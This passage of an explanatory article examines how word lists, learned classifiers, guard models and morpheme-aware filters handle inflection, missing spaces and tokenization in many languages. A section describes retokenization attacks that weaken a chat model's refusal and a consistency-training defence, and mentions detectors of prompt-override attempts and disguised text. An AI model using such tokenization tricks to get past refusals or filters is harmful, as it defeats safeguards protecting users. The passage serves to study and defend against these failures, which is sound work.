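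That exception handles missing spaces but not attached endings. Knowing Machines' *9 Ways To See A Dataset* traces C4's list to engineers at the image company Shutterstock, who wanted to keep offensive suggestions out of a search box. The list, *Our List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words*, now has versions for Turkish, Finnish, Hungarian and Korean, languages in which endings attach directly to nouns. mC4 keeps the boundary rule for these languages, so it finds a listed noun only in the forms the list includes. The list has no version for Tamil, Kiswahili or Quechua.

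The pipeline for *Mangosteen* (2025), a Thai training corpus of 47 billion tokens, combines C4 quality filters revised for Thai with content filters trained on Thai text. It reduced 202 million documents to 25 million and improved a small model's score on a test of Thai writing from 3 to 11. These results reflect many changes at once, so they don't isolate the effect of word boundaries.

The English filter has a large effect even with its strict boundaries. Hugging Face lists about 364.9 million training pages in C4 with the word list and 393.4 million without it, so the list removed 28.5 million pages, or 7.3%. Those pages held 75 of 380 gigabytes, or 20% of the data, so they were on average about three times as large as the pages that remained. One listed word is enough to remove a page, and a longer page is more likely to contain one. A false alarm can therefore remove far more harmless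 text than the matched word.

### A word list in eleven languages

Sabadin and colleagues tested the same kind of filter in eleven languages, alongside a toxicity classifier and three guard models. Their word list came from HurtLex, a collection of offensive words that its makers translated semi-automatically from an Italian source. The filter searched the words of each test case for dictionary forms, except in Mandarin, where it searched for substrings. Some of the harmless cases quote hate speech to object to it.

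| Language | Harmless cases flagged (%) | Implicit hate missed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| English | 52.7 | 60.7 |
| Mandarin | 41.5 | 54.3 |
| Spanish | 36.5 | 62.9 |
| Italian | 32.5 | 75.0 |
| Dutch | 30.8 | 67.1 |
| German | 30.6 | 83.4 |
| Portuguese | 29.0 | 75.4 |
| French | 21.1 | 73.6 |
| Polish | 13.6 | 85.0 |
| Arabic | 4.3 | 100.0 |
| Hindi in Latin script | 0.0 | 100.0 |

This looks at first like good evidence for premise 4. English and Mandarin, whose nouns take few endings or none, are at the top, while Polish, with its many case endings, and Arabic, with its attached article and conjunctions, are near the bottom. A filter that fails to recognise inflected words would flag less in Polish and Arabic.

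Nearly every part of the ranking has other possible explanations. The Hindi test cases are in Latin letters, while the list is in Devanagari, the usual script for Hindi, so that result has nothing to do with grammar. Mandarin had the more permissive matching rule. Only the English cases include reclaimed slurs and harmless words that look like slurs, which a word list is especially likely to flag. For Arabic, the list's thin coverage is as plausible a cause as attached morphemes. Dialect is another possible cause, since the Arabic cases in *Multilingual HateCheck* (Röttger, Seelawi and colleagues, 2022), the source of the test cases outside English, are in Egyptian Arabic. If the list contains mostly Standard Arabic words, it would miss many Egyptian ones, with or without anything attached.

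The column of missed hate is even less useful for this purpose, because its sentences contain no explicit insults that a word boundary could hide. The filter still caught 39.3% of them in English, largely because they contained names of groups, such as "gay" and "black", that were on its list. The same words caused many of its false alarms. In English it passed only 47.3% of the harmless sentences, so it flagged a larger share of them than of the hateful ones. Averaging the two percentages gives a balanced accuracy of 0.43, where guessing would give 0.5. The filter scored no higher than 0.53 in any language.

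Sabadin and colleagues conclude that the list's coverage of a language determines which error its speakers experience. Languages with more false alarms tend to have fewer misses (rank correlation −0.91), which supports this conclusion. But the same pattern could arise if inflection hid listed words from the filter, since that would also reduce false alarms and increase misses. All three researchers disclose ties to a company that develops detection systems based on behaviour instead of vocabulary, and they have released the filter's result for each case.

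Those verdicts would allow a better test. Röttger and colleagues generated 88.6% of their cases by inserting different group names into templates, and for German they needed separate versions for gender, number and case. German nouns can change form with case. For example, "the student" is "der Student" as the subject of a sentence and "den Studenten" as the object, so a whole-word filter for "Student" catches the first and misses the second. Comparing verdicts on listed group names with and without such endings would measure the effect of inflection while holding the list's coverage constant. The sentences around the names would still differ, so matched pairs would be better.

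Reports on moderation in less widely supported languages mostly give other causes for its failures. Sabadin and colleagues cite Amnesty International's finding that Meta's systems failed to detect content against the Tigrayan community during the war in northern Ethiopia. They also cite *AfriHate*, a project covering 15 African languages, which describes cases in the Global South where moderation was absent and others where filters censored harmless text because they matched keywords out of context. Neither report, as they summarise it, lists inflection or clitics as a cause. Inflection and clitics could both have contributed in Ethiopia, since Amharic roots have no fixed string for a word list to match, but a platform with hardly any moderation in a language will miss harmful text whatever the language's grammar.

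## Learned filters and token boundaries

A learned classifier, unlike a word list, has no rule that a person could apply by hand, so experiments are needed to test whether premise 4 holds for it, that is, whether its output changes when something changes at a word or morpheme boundary. The tokens a classifier reads can change because a program divides the same text differently or because the text itself is different. The distinction matters a great deal in practice because people typing into a chat box can change the text but not how the program divides it.

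### The same string with different tokens

A tokenizer works in two directions. Encoding turns a string into tokens, and decoding joins tokens back into a string. *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior* uses the symbols τ for encoding and κ for decoding. Encoding a string x gives its canonical tokenization, τ(x). Decoding a token sequence gives exactly one string, but many sequences can decode to the same string. They form the set

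S(x) = {t : κ(t) = x}.

The string "cat" has two gaps between its letters, and a program could cut at both, either or neither. The string therefore has up to four token sequences: cat, c + at, ca + t and c + a + t. A string of n characters has n − 1 gaps, so it has at most 2^(n−1) token sequences. That is 8 for "cats" and 8,192 for the 14 letters of "kitaplarımızda" ("in our books"). The number is lower if the vocabulary lacks some of the pieces. For example, "cats" has only five sequences if the vocabulary lacks "ca" and "ts". But the number grows so fast with length that nobody could list every sequence for a long sentence.

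This matters to an operator who wants to stop a language model from writing a word. The model writes one token at a time, so the operator might ban the token "cat" by setting its probability to zero and raising the other probabilities in proportion. But the probability of a string is the sum of the probabilities of all its token sequences:

P(x) = Σ P(t), for all t in S(x).

The ban removes only one term from this sum. Here are some invented figures for a model that is about to write a single word:

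| What the model writes | Before the ban | After the ban |
|---|---|---|
| cat | 90% | 0% |
| c + at | 0.6% | 6% |
| ca + t | 0.3% | 3% |
| c + a + t | 0.1% | 1% |
| another word | 9% | 90% |

The probability of the string "cat" falls from 91% to 10%, so the ban makes the word rarer without preventing it. The other three sequences had negligible probability before the ban because trained models put nearly all of a string's probability on its canonical tokenization, but the ban made them ten times as likely. The ban has no effect on "cats" if that word has its own token, or on the separate token that many vocabularies contain for "cat" after a space. If the tokenizer divides "catalogue" into "cat" and "alogue", the ban also makes a harmless word less likely.

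An operator can avoid the problem by decoding the output and searching the text, where "cat" is the same string whichever tokens produced it. The operator then only has to choose between whole-word and substring matching, as with any word list.

### How well models read unusual tokens

A learned classifier takes tokens as input, so dividing the same text differently could change its output. Language models can often recombine the fragments. *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior* measures how reliably this works in OLMo 2, an open model with 7 billion parameters. The researchers made 526 splits in 20 sentences, one token at a time, and recorded how each changed the probability of a fixed continuation. The median split reduced the probability by about 10%, and 39% of the splits increased it, but the worst made the continuation about 56 times less likely. The average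 effect of many splits can therefore look small even when a few do serious damage.

Further cuts made the continuation less likely in every sentence tested, but at very different rates. Differences between sentences explained 43% of the variation, more than the general effect of adding cuts (36%) or their placement (21%). A filter's results on a few retokenized texts would therefore poorly predict its results on others.

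The researchers also compared a model's ability to recognise what a request is about with its tendency to refuse harmful ones. They used two probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal state. One separated harmful requests from harmless ones, and they took its output as a sign of whether the model was about to refuse. The other sorted harmful requests into six topics. The researchers trained both probes on canonical tokenizations, then applied them to other tokenizations of new requests.

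| Tokenization of harmful requests | Refusal probe correct | Topic probe correct |
|---|---|---|
| Canonical | 100% | 76% |
| Random | 60% | 57% |
| Chosen to weaken refusal | 32% | 59% |

Random tokenization damaged both signals. Tokenizations chosen to weaken refusal damaged the refusal signal much more, but left the topic signal about where random ones had, still well above the 35% accuracy of always guessing the most common topic. The greater damage to refusal is expected because the search targeted it, so it is more informative that refusal could fail without any further loss of understanding. The probe results come from one model and only 63 harmful requests.

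The model could still refuse. When the researchers added the missing signal back into its internal state, it refused 79% of the requests it had previously answered unsafely. A random signal of the same strength produced no refusals.

A guard model's verdict is plausibly fragile in the same way, since it is also a judgement added to a model that can already interpret language. This is an inference, because these experiments used chat models, not filters.

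### Training for consistency

The same researchers tried to repair the weakness by training a model to behave the same way under every tokenization of a prompt. They gave a frozen copy of the model the canonical tokens, gave the model in training a different tokenization of the same prompt, and penalised it for departing from the frozen copy's behaviour. For each prompt they sampled eight alternative tokenizations, which had on average 3.6 times as many tokens as the canonical one.

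After the training, the success rate of deliberate attacks through tokenization fell from 40% to 2%, while the model's refusal rate on harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones rose only from 6.5% to 6.8%. The model lost some accuracy on benchmarks of general ability. The results also depended on the training data. Training on harmless prompts alone made the model's internal states for different tokenizations of harmful prompts much more alike, but this was not enough to prevent the attacks, which still succeeded 31.5% of the time.

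There is a mathematical reason to vary the tokens of the input and not those of the answer. Suppose a model has to predict a word that the training program randomly splits in one of two ways. Even a perfect model can't know which split comes next, and this adds at least log 2 (about 0.69) to its average loss. Varying the input adds nothing to the lowest possible loss, because the right answer depends only on the text. Varying the input suits a guard model that answers only "flag" or "pass", because its developers can train it on many tokenizations of a text and keep the same label for all of them.

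Most operators don't need this training to deal with retokenization, because their service encodes users' plain text itself and always produces the canonical sequence. Only someone who runs an open model, or uses an interface that accepts token numbers, can submit a different sequence. The operator of such an interface can decode the submitted tokens and encode the text again. Since τ(κ(t)) = τ(x) for every t in S(x), the filter then always receives the canonical tokens. Someone who runs the model on their own computer could skip this step, but they could also switch off the filter.

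Ordinary grammar doesn't produce this case. The word "cats", for example, already reaches the filter in its canonical tokens, so decoding and re-encoding it wouldn't change them.

### Missing word boundaries

*HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) contains the most direct early test of a changed boundary. It is a set of 3,728 short English texts in 29 categories, one of which contains 141 hateful sentences with a space missing between two words. A harmless sentence with the same change would be "I fed mycat".

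A missing space changes the tokens as well as the text. BERT's tokenizer, WordPiece, distinguishes the start of a word from its inside, so the "cat" in "mycat" can't be the same token as the word "cat", even if the tokenizer splits "mycat" between "my" and "cat".

Röttger and colleagues tested two classifiers they built from BERT and two commercial services, Google Jigsaw's Perspective and Two Hat's SiftNinja. The table compares their accuracy on text with missing word boundaries with their average accuracy over the 13 categories of hateful text in ordinary spelling.

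| System | Ordinary spelling | Missing boundary | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT trained on tweets collected by Davidson and colleagues | 83.5% | 68.1% | −15.4 |
| BERT trained on tweets collected by Founta and colleagues | 73.3% | 51.1% | −22.2 |
| Perspective, December 2020 | 95.2% | 80.1% | −15.1 |
| SiftNinja, January 2021 | 7.0% | 13.5% | +6.5 |

SiftNinja let through nearly all the hateful sentences regardless of spelling, so we can learn little about boundaries from its result. The other three systems scored 15 to 22 points lower when a space was missing. The sentences in the two columns are not matched pairs, so part of the difference may come from their content, but a drop this large in three systems is good evidence that the learned filters of the time were sensitive to a missing space.

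The drop probably overstates the effect of ordinary grammar. A classifier trained on tweets gets many examples of "cats" and few of "mycat". The second word in a joined pair probably also loses more of its usual representation than a stem does when it takes a familiar ending.

The results in other languages are quite different. For the multilingual version of the test, Röttger and colleagues built a classifier from XLM-T, a model that other researchers had trained on tweets in more than 30 languages. Of the eight languages tested with missing spaces, only German had a clear drop in accuracy, from an average of about 84% on hateful text in ordinary spelling to 80.6%. Accuracy with missing spaces ranged from 71.6% in Polish to 95.0% in Portuguese, but the classifier was also less accurate in Polish on hateful text in ordinary spelling, averaging about 71%, compared with about 87% in Portuguese.

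The tokenizer is one possible reason. XLM-T uses Unigram, while BERT uses WordPiece. Security researchers reported in 2025 that altered words affected classifiers with BPE or WordPiece tokenizers but not those with Unigram tokenizers. The results for missing boundaries fit that pattern, but the classifiers also differed in their training data, and the multilingual sentences were not translations of the English ones. Perspective also had a drop, but without knowing how it processed text in 2020, we can't count that as evidence for or against the explanation.

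### Newer models on similar tests

There are few later results on missing boundaries. Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher (2025), in *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions*, gave the English test to three general language models without training them for the task. Mistral 7B misclassified 29.6% of the sentences with missing boundaries, about the same as the better of the two BERT classifiers. The paper's list of the twelve main sources of error for Llama 3 8B and Flan-T5 doesn't include this category. All three models are small and old by current standards, and an error rate for one category doesn't isolate the effect of the missing space without results for the same sentences with the space restored.

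*SEAHateCheck* (Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues, 2026) tests newer models on a successor for languages of Southeast Asia. It includes altered spellings only for Mandarin and Singlish, the variety of English spoken in Singapore, but its results in ordinary spelling are relevant to token boundaries because Vietnamese words take no endings, while Tamil words take long strings of them. If badly placed token boundaries were a serious obstacle for every learned filter, all the models should do much worse in Tamil than in Vietnamese.

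| Model | F1 in Vietnamese | F1 in Tamil |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 77.2 | 58.3 |
| DeepSeek | 77.3 | 68.0 |
| Gemma | 83.1 | 78.4 |
| o3 | 87.6 | 86.0 |
| Gemini | 79.8 | 81.1 |

F1 combines the share of flagged texts that are hateful with the share of hateful texts that the model flags. Qwen scores 19 points lower in Tamil than in Vietnamese, OpenAI's o3 scores less than 2 points lower, and Gemini scores higher in Tamil. Grammar and a shortage of Tamil training data may both contribute to Qwen's lower score in Tamil. After Ng and colleagues trained Qwen on 5,000 labelled comments in each language, its score rose by almost 12 points in Tamil and less than 3 in Vietnamese. The tokenizer had not changed, so at least part of the gap could be closed without changing it.

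The most common failure in these tests is a verdict that stays the same when it should change. In the original English test, both BERT classifiers correctly passed only about 12% of the sentences that negate a hateful statement, and Perspective passed less than 4%. Ng and colleagues found that newer models still had trouble with negation, and even more with texts that quote hate in order to condemn it. Premise 4 concerns filters that react to changes that don't matter, but these filters also missed a small word that reversed the meaning of the sentence, so making them more invariant to all changes would not have helped.

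### Perspective's byte-level classifier

A classifier can avoid bad token boundaries by having no fixed tokens. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes a later version of Jigsaw's Perspective that works this way. The classifier receives the individual bytes of a text and learns how to group them while it learns its main task.

At each position, it considers blocks of one, two, three and four bytes. For the "t" in "cats", these are "t", "ts", "cat" and "cats". A small part of the network gives each block a score, and a standard formula turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

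weight of block b = exp(score of b) / sum of exp(score) over all four blocks.

If the scores for the four blocks were 0, 0, 2 and 1, the weights would be about 0.08, 0.08, 0.61 and 0.22. The classifier then represents that position by a weighted average of the blocks, in this case mostly "cat". It can combine several divisions of the text instead of choosing one, and further training can change the weights. A conventional tokenizer divides the text before the classifier starts, and the classifier can't change those divisions.

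The blocks of each size start at regular intervals, so a stem can be split between two blocks. The three-byte blocks in "my cats" are "my " (including the space), "cat" and "s", while those in "a cats" are "a c" and "ats". To compensate, the network first mixes each byte with its neighbours. After the weighting, it halves the length of the sequence by merging positions and passes the result to a transformer, the type of network that language models use. Lees and colleagues built versions with 102 million and 268 million parameters.

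They compared the smaller version with several fixed-vocabulary classifiers on English comments with altered spellings. All the classifiers performed about equally well on the unaltered comments. All of them got worse as the level of alteration rose, but the byte-level classifier did best at every level.

Lees and colleagues then trained two of the classifiers on altered comments. They measured AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen toxic comment higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5. The byte-level classifier reached 0.860, fully recovering its earlier performance. mT5-small, a model with a fixed vocabulary, reached 0.845, about 2 points below its earlier level. So the byte-level design helped, but the classifier with ordinary tokens also recovered most of its lost performance.

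Lees and colleagues also tested classifiers on ordinary comments in 12 languages. If bad token boundaries caused many misses in languages with attached endings, the byte-level classifier should have had its largest advantage in those languages. It did in Korean, where its AUC was 0.938 compared with 0.874 for mT5-base, a larger model with a fixed vocabulary. But the two were equal in Czech, which has many case endings, and nearly equal in Arabic, and the byte-level classifier scored lower in Japanese (0.867 compared with 0.887). A larger version of the byte-level classifier scored lower in Korean than the smaller one, so even the Korean result may partly reflect chance. The byte-level classifier's training also included billions of online comments that mT5's did not, so its small average lead (0.910 compared with 0.906) is hard to attribute to bytes.

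Jigsaw launched the larger version on 9 December 2021 for ten new languages and kept the existing models for the languages that Perspective already supported. The *HateCheck* result for Perspective, from a year earlier, is therefore for a different classifier. Jigsaw will close the whole service on 31 December 2026. Its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* cites lower demand for a standalone tool as AI has become more capable, and says Jigsaw will not directly help customers move to another tool.

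### Changing the tokenizer or watching its output

A developer can also keep a conventional classifier and change how it divides text. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* documents two small classifiers built on BERT-type models, with 86 million and 22 million parameters, that label a prompt as benign or malicious. They look for attempts to override a language model's instructions or safety training, so they should not flag a sentence merely for being hateful. Meta says it changed the tokenization to counter attacks that exploit it. The company took the problem seriously enough to make this change, but it reports no separate measurement of how much the change helped.

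*Broken-Token* (Zychlinski and Kainan, 2025) uses the average number of characters per token to detect disguised text. BPE merges common strings, so it needs few tokens for ordinary English and many for disguised text. In one example, GPT-4o's tokenizer divides 613 characters of English into 128 tokens, or 4.8 characters per token, and a disguised version of the same length into 294 tokens, or 2.1 characters per token. The method flags any text whose average is below a threshold, which is 2.92 for this tokenizer.

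Zychlinski and Kainan tested the rule on about 20,000 English prompts and 100,000 disguised ones. It classified 99.7% to 99.9% of them correctly, depending on the tokenizer. These figures are somewhat optimistic because they chose each threshold using the same prompts they used to measure accuracy. But the gap between the two kinds of text is so wide that similar new prompts would probably give similar results.

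The rule detects unusual text, whether or not it is harmful. It would let through a hateful sentence in standard English, and adding a plural ending to one noun would hardly change the average. It therefore doesn't help with harmful text that a filter might miss because of ordinary grammar.

The rule can also produce false alarms in other languages, because tokenizers divide many of them into short pieces. Zychlinski and Kainan found that it became much worse at telling disguised English from ordinary Chinese or Arabic. Their solution is to run a second tokenizer, from the older model GPT-2, which is mainly English and often splits a Chinese character. In their example, three Chinese characters become six tokens. Each token decodes separately to at least one character, so the total is higher than in the original text. The program uses this excess to identify the script and can then avoid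 treating the text as disguised English.

This solution would probably not help with Turkish, which uses the Latin alphabet. If a tokenizer divides the 14 letters of "kitaplarımızda" into five tokens, the average is 2.8 letters per token, which is below the threshold for GPT-4o's tokenizer. Whole texts in Turkish may well have a higher average, but an operator would have to check this for each language before using the rule. Otherwise, the filter could flag people for using long words with many endings.

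### Guard models in eleven languages

The guard models that Sabadin and colleagues tested alongside their word list are more recent than most of the classifiers above. They tested Qwen3Guard with 0.6 and 8 billion parameters, and PolyGuard with 7 billion. For each language, they calculated the AUC, which is how often a model gave an implicitly hateful sentence a higher score than a harmless look-alike (guessing would give 0.5). The last column gives the accuracy of individual native speakers on the same sentences, averaged over the hateful and harmless ones.

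| Language | Qwen3Guard 0.6B | Qwen3Guard 8B | PolyGuard | Native speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| Dutch | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Italian | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Portuguese | 0.66 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Spanish | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| French | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Mandarin | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| German | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.91 |
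| Polish | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| Arabic | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| Hindi in Latin script | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.92 |

In Arabic and Hindi, the guard models did little better than guessing, although native speakers had little difficulty with the same sentences. The tokenizer is a possible cause, since Arabic writers attach articles and conjunctions to nouns, and a tokenizer may have few long tokens for Hindi written in Latin letters.

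Model size made a large difference in the other nine languages. The average score there rose from 0.65 for the small Qwen3Guard to 0.81 for the large one. The two models share a tokenizer, so poor token boundaries had not set the limit on the small model's performance in those languages. The small model scored lowest in German and Polish, where nouns or the words around them change with case, but the large model almost closed the gap between Polish and Mandarin, which has hardly any endings. This would be expected if larger models are better at recombining fragments, though they are also better at most other tasks.

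Larger models did barely better in Arabic and Hindi. The tokenizer may have destroyed useful information, or the models may have had too little suitable training data. PolyGuard's 17 training languages include Arabic and Hindi, but its training data may contain little Egyptian Arabic or Hindi written in Latin letters, the varieties tested. An older toxicity classifier scored 0.64 in Hindi, higher than any of the guard models, but it differed from them in training data and purpose as well as tokenizer.

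The test was not designed to compare languages so closely, either. Native speakers wrote or adapted the sentences separately for each language, so some sets may be harder than others. The hateful sentences came from only about 20 templates per language, so chance could affect the results a lot. All three guard models were also built to judge requests to an AI system under a broad safety policy, not to recognise hate speech. The models might do better in Arabic on the task they were built for.

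Sabadin and colleagues did not vary the tokenizer or measure how it divided the sentences, so their results can't separate its effect from these other causes. Separating them would require guard models that differ only in their tokenizers, as the 14 language models in TokSuite do, and pairs of texts that differ only in an ending or a clitic.

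## How a morpheme-aware filter works and what it misses

According to premise 5, a filter that splits words into stems and attached pieces gives the same result when a word gains an ending or a clitic. Developers can add this analysis by reducing words to their dictionary forms before looking them up in a list, giving a classifier the stems and endings as separate inputs, or training a classifier on tokens that follow morpheme boundaries.

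### Dictionary forms and a list

The simplest design keeps the word list but looks up each word's dictionary form instead of the word as written. *A Syntactically Expressive Morphological Analyzer for Turkish* (Öztürel, Kayadelen and Demirşahin, 2019) describes a free Google program that could supply those forms. Its first layer undoes sound changes, such as turning "kitabının" ("of his or her book") back into "kitap" and its endings. Its second layer has a lexicon of 47,202 entries and rules for which endings can follow which roots. The rules cover 51 inflectional pieces, such as the plural, and 72 derivational ones, which form new words.

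With "kitap" on the list, working through three examples by hand gives:

| Step | kitabı | kitaplarda | kitaplar da |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split at spaces | kitabı | kitaplarda | kitaplar / da |
| Undo sound changes | kitapı | kitaplarda | kitaplar / da |
| Separate the endings | kitap + ı | kitap + lar + da ("in") | kitap + lar / da ("too") |
| Keep the dictionary form | kitap | kitap | kitap / da |
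| Compare with the list | flags | flags | flags |

Both readings of "kitabı" (the object form and "his or her book") lead to "kitap", so the filter doesn't need to distinguish them. The two kinds of "da" cause no trouble either. *Detecting Clitics Related Orthographic Errors in Turkish* (Arıkan, Güngör and Uskudarli, 2019) shows a Turkish analyser's output for a sentence with both. The analyser labels the separate "de" as a conjunction and reduces "sende" ("with you") to "sen" ("you") plus a location ending.

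How much this design helps depends on which rule it replaces. Duygu (2025), in *Turkish Morphology / No NER, No Parsing, No Problem*, ran a Turkish tagger over 100 news articles. About 41% of the 8,868 nouns had a case ending, so a whole-word list of bare nouns would have missed at least that share. A substring rule would have found most of them. Only 29 of the 555 nouns with the object ending, or 5.2%, had a softened final consonant like the one in "kitabı". Matching dictionary forms therefore probably prevents few misses in Turkish compared with a substring rule, and its main advantage is avoiding accidental matches inside unrelated words. The counts come from the tagger, so they include its mistakes.

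The list entries have to go through the same program as the text. In one of Duygu's examples, the tagger reduces the noun "açıklama" ("statement") to the verb "açıkla" ("explain"). If an operator listed "açıklama" without reducing it, the filter would miss the word. Reducing the entry to "açıkla" would fix this, but the filter would then also flag every form of the verb.

### Stems and endings in a classifier

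A word list discards the endings once it has the dictionary form, but a classifier can use them. Suppose a simple classifier adds up one weight per morpheme and flags any total above 1. It has learned a weight of 2 for "şeker" ("sugar"), 0 for -ler (plural) and -de ("in"), and −1.5 for -siz ("without"). "Şekerlerde" ("in the sugars") scores 2 and gets flagged, while "şekersiz" ("sugar-free") scores 0.5 and passes. The classifier can flag "şekerlerde" even if that word never appeared in its training data, as long as it has learned the morphemes from other words.

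Klemen, Krsnik and Robnik-Šikonja (2022), in *Enhancing Deep Neural Networks with Morphological Information*, built comment filters along similar lines:

1. A tagger labels each word with its part of speech and with grammatical features such as number, case and tense.
2. The program turns each label into a short list of numbers.
3. It combines these across the comment, for example by averaging them.
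4. It joins the result to a neural network's representation of the whole comment, and a final layer gives the verdict.

The extra information brought no practical improvement in comment filtering. But these filters only added grammatical labels and did not reduce words to stems. Klemen and colleagues also mention a system for recognising names that splits words into dictionary forms and affixes before passing them to BERT. That system is closer to the design in the sugar example.

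### A tokenizer that follows morphemes

The third option is to change the tokens themselves. Rathore and colleagues do this by altering how byte-pair encoding (BPE) chooses its merges. If a pair of symbols occurs f times, and merging it would cross a morpheme boundary in χ of those cases, its score is

f × (1 − χ/f)^γ,

where γ sets how strict the rule is. In the training text of "low", "lower", "newest" and "widest" with "newer" added twice, ordinary BPE merges w+e first, because that pair occurs 10 times. All 10 merges would cross the boundary between a stem and a suffix, so the new score is 0. The pair e+s occurs 9 times, always inside the suffix -est, so it keeps its score of 9 and merges first.

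Moving the boundaries can't help with Amharic, where no string of characters spells the root in all its forms. After separating the consonants from the vowels, the program that Antall and Saha built searches the consonants for a root from its list, allowing only small gaps between them. Without that limit, a root of three consonants could match almost any long word. In "it was broken" (t-s-b-r), the program finds s-b-r, treats whatever comes before the root as a prefix and whatever follows it as a suffix, and stores the vowels as a separate pattern. The same steps give these tokens for other forms:

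| Word | Meaning | Prefix | Root | Vowel pattern | Suffix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ሰበረ (säbbärä) | he broke | none | s-b-r | ä-ä-ä | none |
| ተሰበረ (täsäbbärä) | it was broken | tä | s-b-r | ä-ä-ä | none |
| ሰበርኩ (säbbärku) | I broke | none | s-b-r | ä-ä-(none) | ku |
| ሰባሪ (säbari) | breaker | none | s-b-r | ä-a-i | none |

A classifier trained on these tokens receives the same root token in all four rows.

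A tokenizer built on grammar does not always give a stem its own token. *வேர்ச்சொல் (VerChol)* (Raja, 2026) describes a Tamil tokenizer that first looks for the whole word in its vocabulary. If that fails, it tries to divide the word into a root and suffixes, then into syllables, and finally into characters. Of 483,313 different words from the Tamil Wikipedia, 35.5% were in the vocabulary as single tokens, 55.5% divided into roots and suffixes, and 9% needed syllables or characters. The vocabulary includes many common inflected forms, and the stems of those words are hidden inside single tokens, just as they would be with BPE.

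The tokenizer in *Morpheus* preserves the exact text, so even when it divides "kitaplarda" and "kitabı" correctly, it gives them different stem tokens, "kitap" and "kitab". It also has to find the stem. It divided 70% of words with rare roots correctly, compared with at most 45% for the other tokenizers that preserve the text.

### What each design keeps constant

Suppose a filter f has a list L of dictionary forms, and let D(w) be the set of dictionary forms that the analyser returns for a word w. The filter flags a text if D(w) contains a form in L for at least one word w in the text. If a change t leaves D(w) the same for every word in a text x, then f(t(x)) = f(x), because the filter uses nothing else. This guarantee requires no training data, but it doesn't cover changes that alter the analyser's output.

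A classifier has no such guarantee, because even if the stem reaches it in the same form, the other inputs have changed, and it must have learned to ignore them. In the table, "guaranteed" assumes a correct analysis, and "learnable" means that the classifier receives the same stem but its output could still change.

| Change | List of dictionary forms | Classifier with stems and endings | Classifier with morpheme tokens |
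|---|---|---|---|
| Ending added, as in "kitaplarda" | guaranteed | learnable | learnable if the stem has its own token |
| Ending changes the stem's spelling, as in "kitabı" | guaranteed | learnable | harder, because the token usually changes |
| Clitic attached, as in "cat's" | guaranteed | learnable | learnable if the stem has its own token |
| Stem used in a compound | only if the analyser splits it | only if the analyser splits it | only if the tokenizer splits it |
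| Stem misspelled | usually fails | morphology doesn't help | morphology doesn't help |
| Sentence paraphrased without the stem | fails | morphology doesn't help | morphology doesn't help |

A morpheme-aware filter catches some forms of compounds and misses others. The lexicon of Öztürel and colleagues stores "milletvekili" ("member of parliament") as a single root, although it combines "millet" ("nation") and "vekil" ("deputy"). Its plural is "milletvekilleri", with the plural ending before the final -i, so a substring rule for "milletvekili" misses it, but the analyser recognises it as the plural of the listed word. If the operator lists only "vekil", the filter misses both the singular and the plural of the compound. Splitting every compound would catch them, but it would also produce false matches, such as "butter" in "butterfly".

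A classifier may still flag a hateful sentence that contains no listed stem, as in the last row of the table, but it could do so without being morpheme-aware.

### Words with several analyses

Hebrew and Arabic writers leave out most vowels, so one written word can have several analyses. The Hebrew form הקפה can mean "orbit", "the coffee" or "her perimeter", according to *What's Wrong with Hebrew NLP?* (2019). A whole-word rule that blocks "coffee" would miss it in this form because Hebrew writers attach the article to the noun. A morpheme-aware filter can separate the article, but only if it chooses the right reading. It needs the grammar of the sentence to choose, but it can't work out the grammar without knowing how the words divide.

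Arabic has the same problem on a larger scale. An analyser can link the plural كتب ("books") to its singular, which a substring rule can't do, but the same three letters also spell "he wrote". *Probabilistic Modelling of Morphologically Rich Languages* (2015) reports at least 15 readings for this form. *Considering a resource-light approach to learning verb valencies* (2012) found an average of about 7.5 analyses per word in an Arabic corpus, compared with 1.7 in Quechua.

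The operator can have the filter flag a word if any of its analyses contains a listed stem, or only if the most likely one does. Checking every analysis increases false alarms. *A Morphology-aware Network for Morphological Disambiguation* (Yildiz, Tirkaz and colleagues, 2017) gives four analyses for the Turkish "dolar", with the roots "dolar" ("dollar"), "dola" ("wrap"), "dol" ("fill") and "do" (the musical note C). If "do" were on the list, a filter that checks every analysis would flag every use of "dolar".

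A filter that uses only the most likely analysis will instead miss some blocked words, particularly when the blocked meaning is the rarer one. The Hebrew form ברכת means "blessing of" about 25 times per million words and "pool of" about 0.8 times, according to *A Novel Challenge Set for Hebrew Morphological Disambiguation and Diacritics Restoration* (2020). A program that always chose "blessing" would be right 97% of the time, but a filter for "pool" that relied on it would miss every ברכת that means "pool of". Rare readings are also hard to learn because annotated texts contain few of them.

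Programs that use the surrounding words can do better. Yildiz and colleagues' network chose the right analysis for 84% of ambiguous words in Turkish, 88% in German and 94% in French. Newer systems may well be more accurate. Many mistakes are also harmless to a filter because the competing analyses share a stem, as they do for "kitabı". In Amharic, Antall and Saha found several analyses for 38% of the distinct words in their data. About two thirds of those words had the same root in every analysis, so the choice affected the root for roughly 13% of all distinct words.

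### Unknown stems and misspellings

An analyser with a fixed lexicon can't analyse a stem that the lexicon lacks. *turkish morphology*, the PyPI documentation for the Google analyser, shows that the analyser returns no analysis for "foo", only a message that this is not accepted as a Turkish word. New slang would often get the same result. The operator can add the slang word to the blocklist, but the filter won't recognise its inflected forms until someone also adds it to the lexicon. Until then, the filter can still compare the unanalysed word with the list, so it handles that word no worse than an ordinary whole-word filter.

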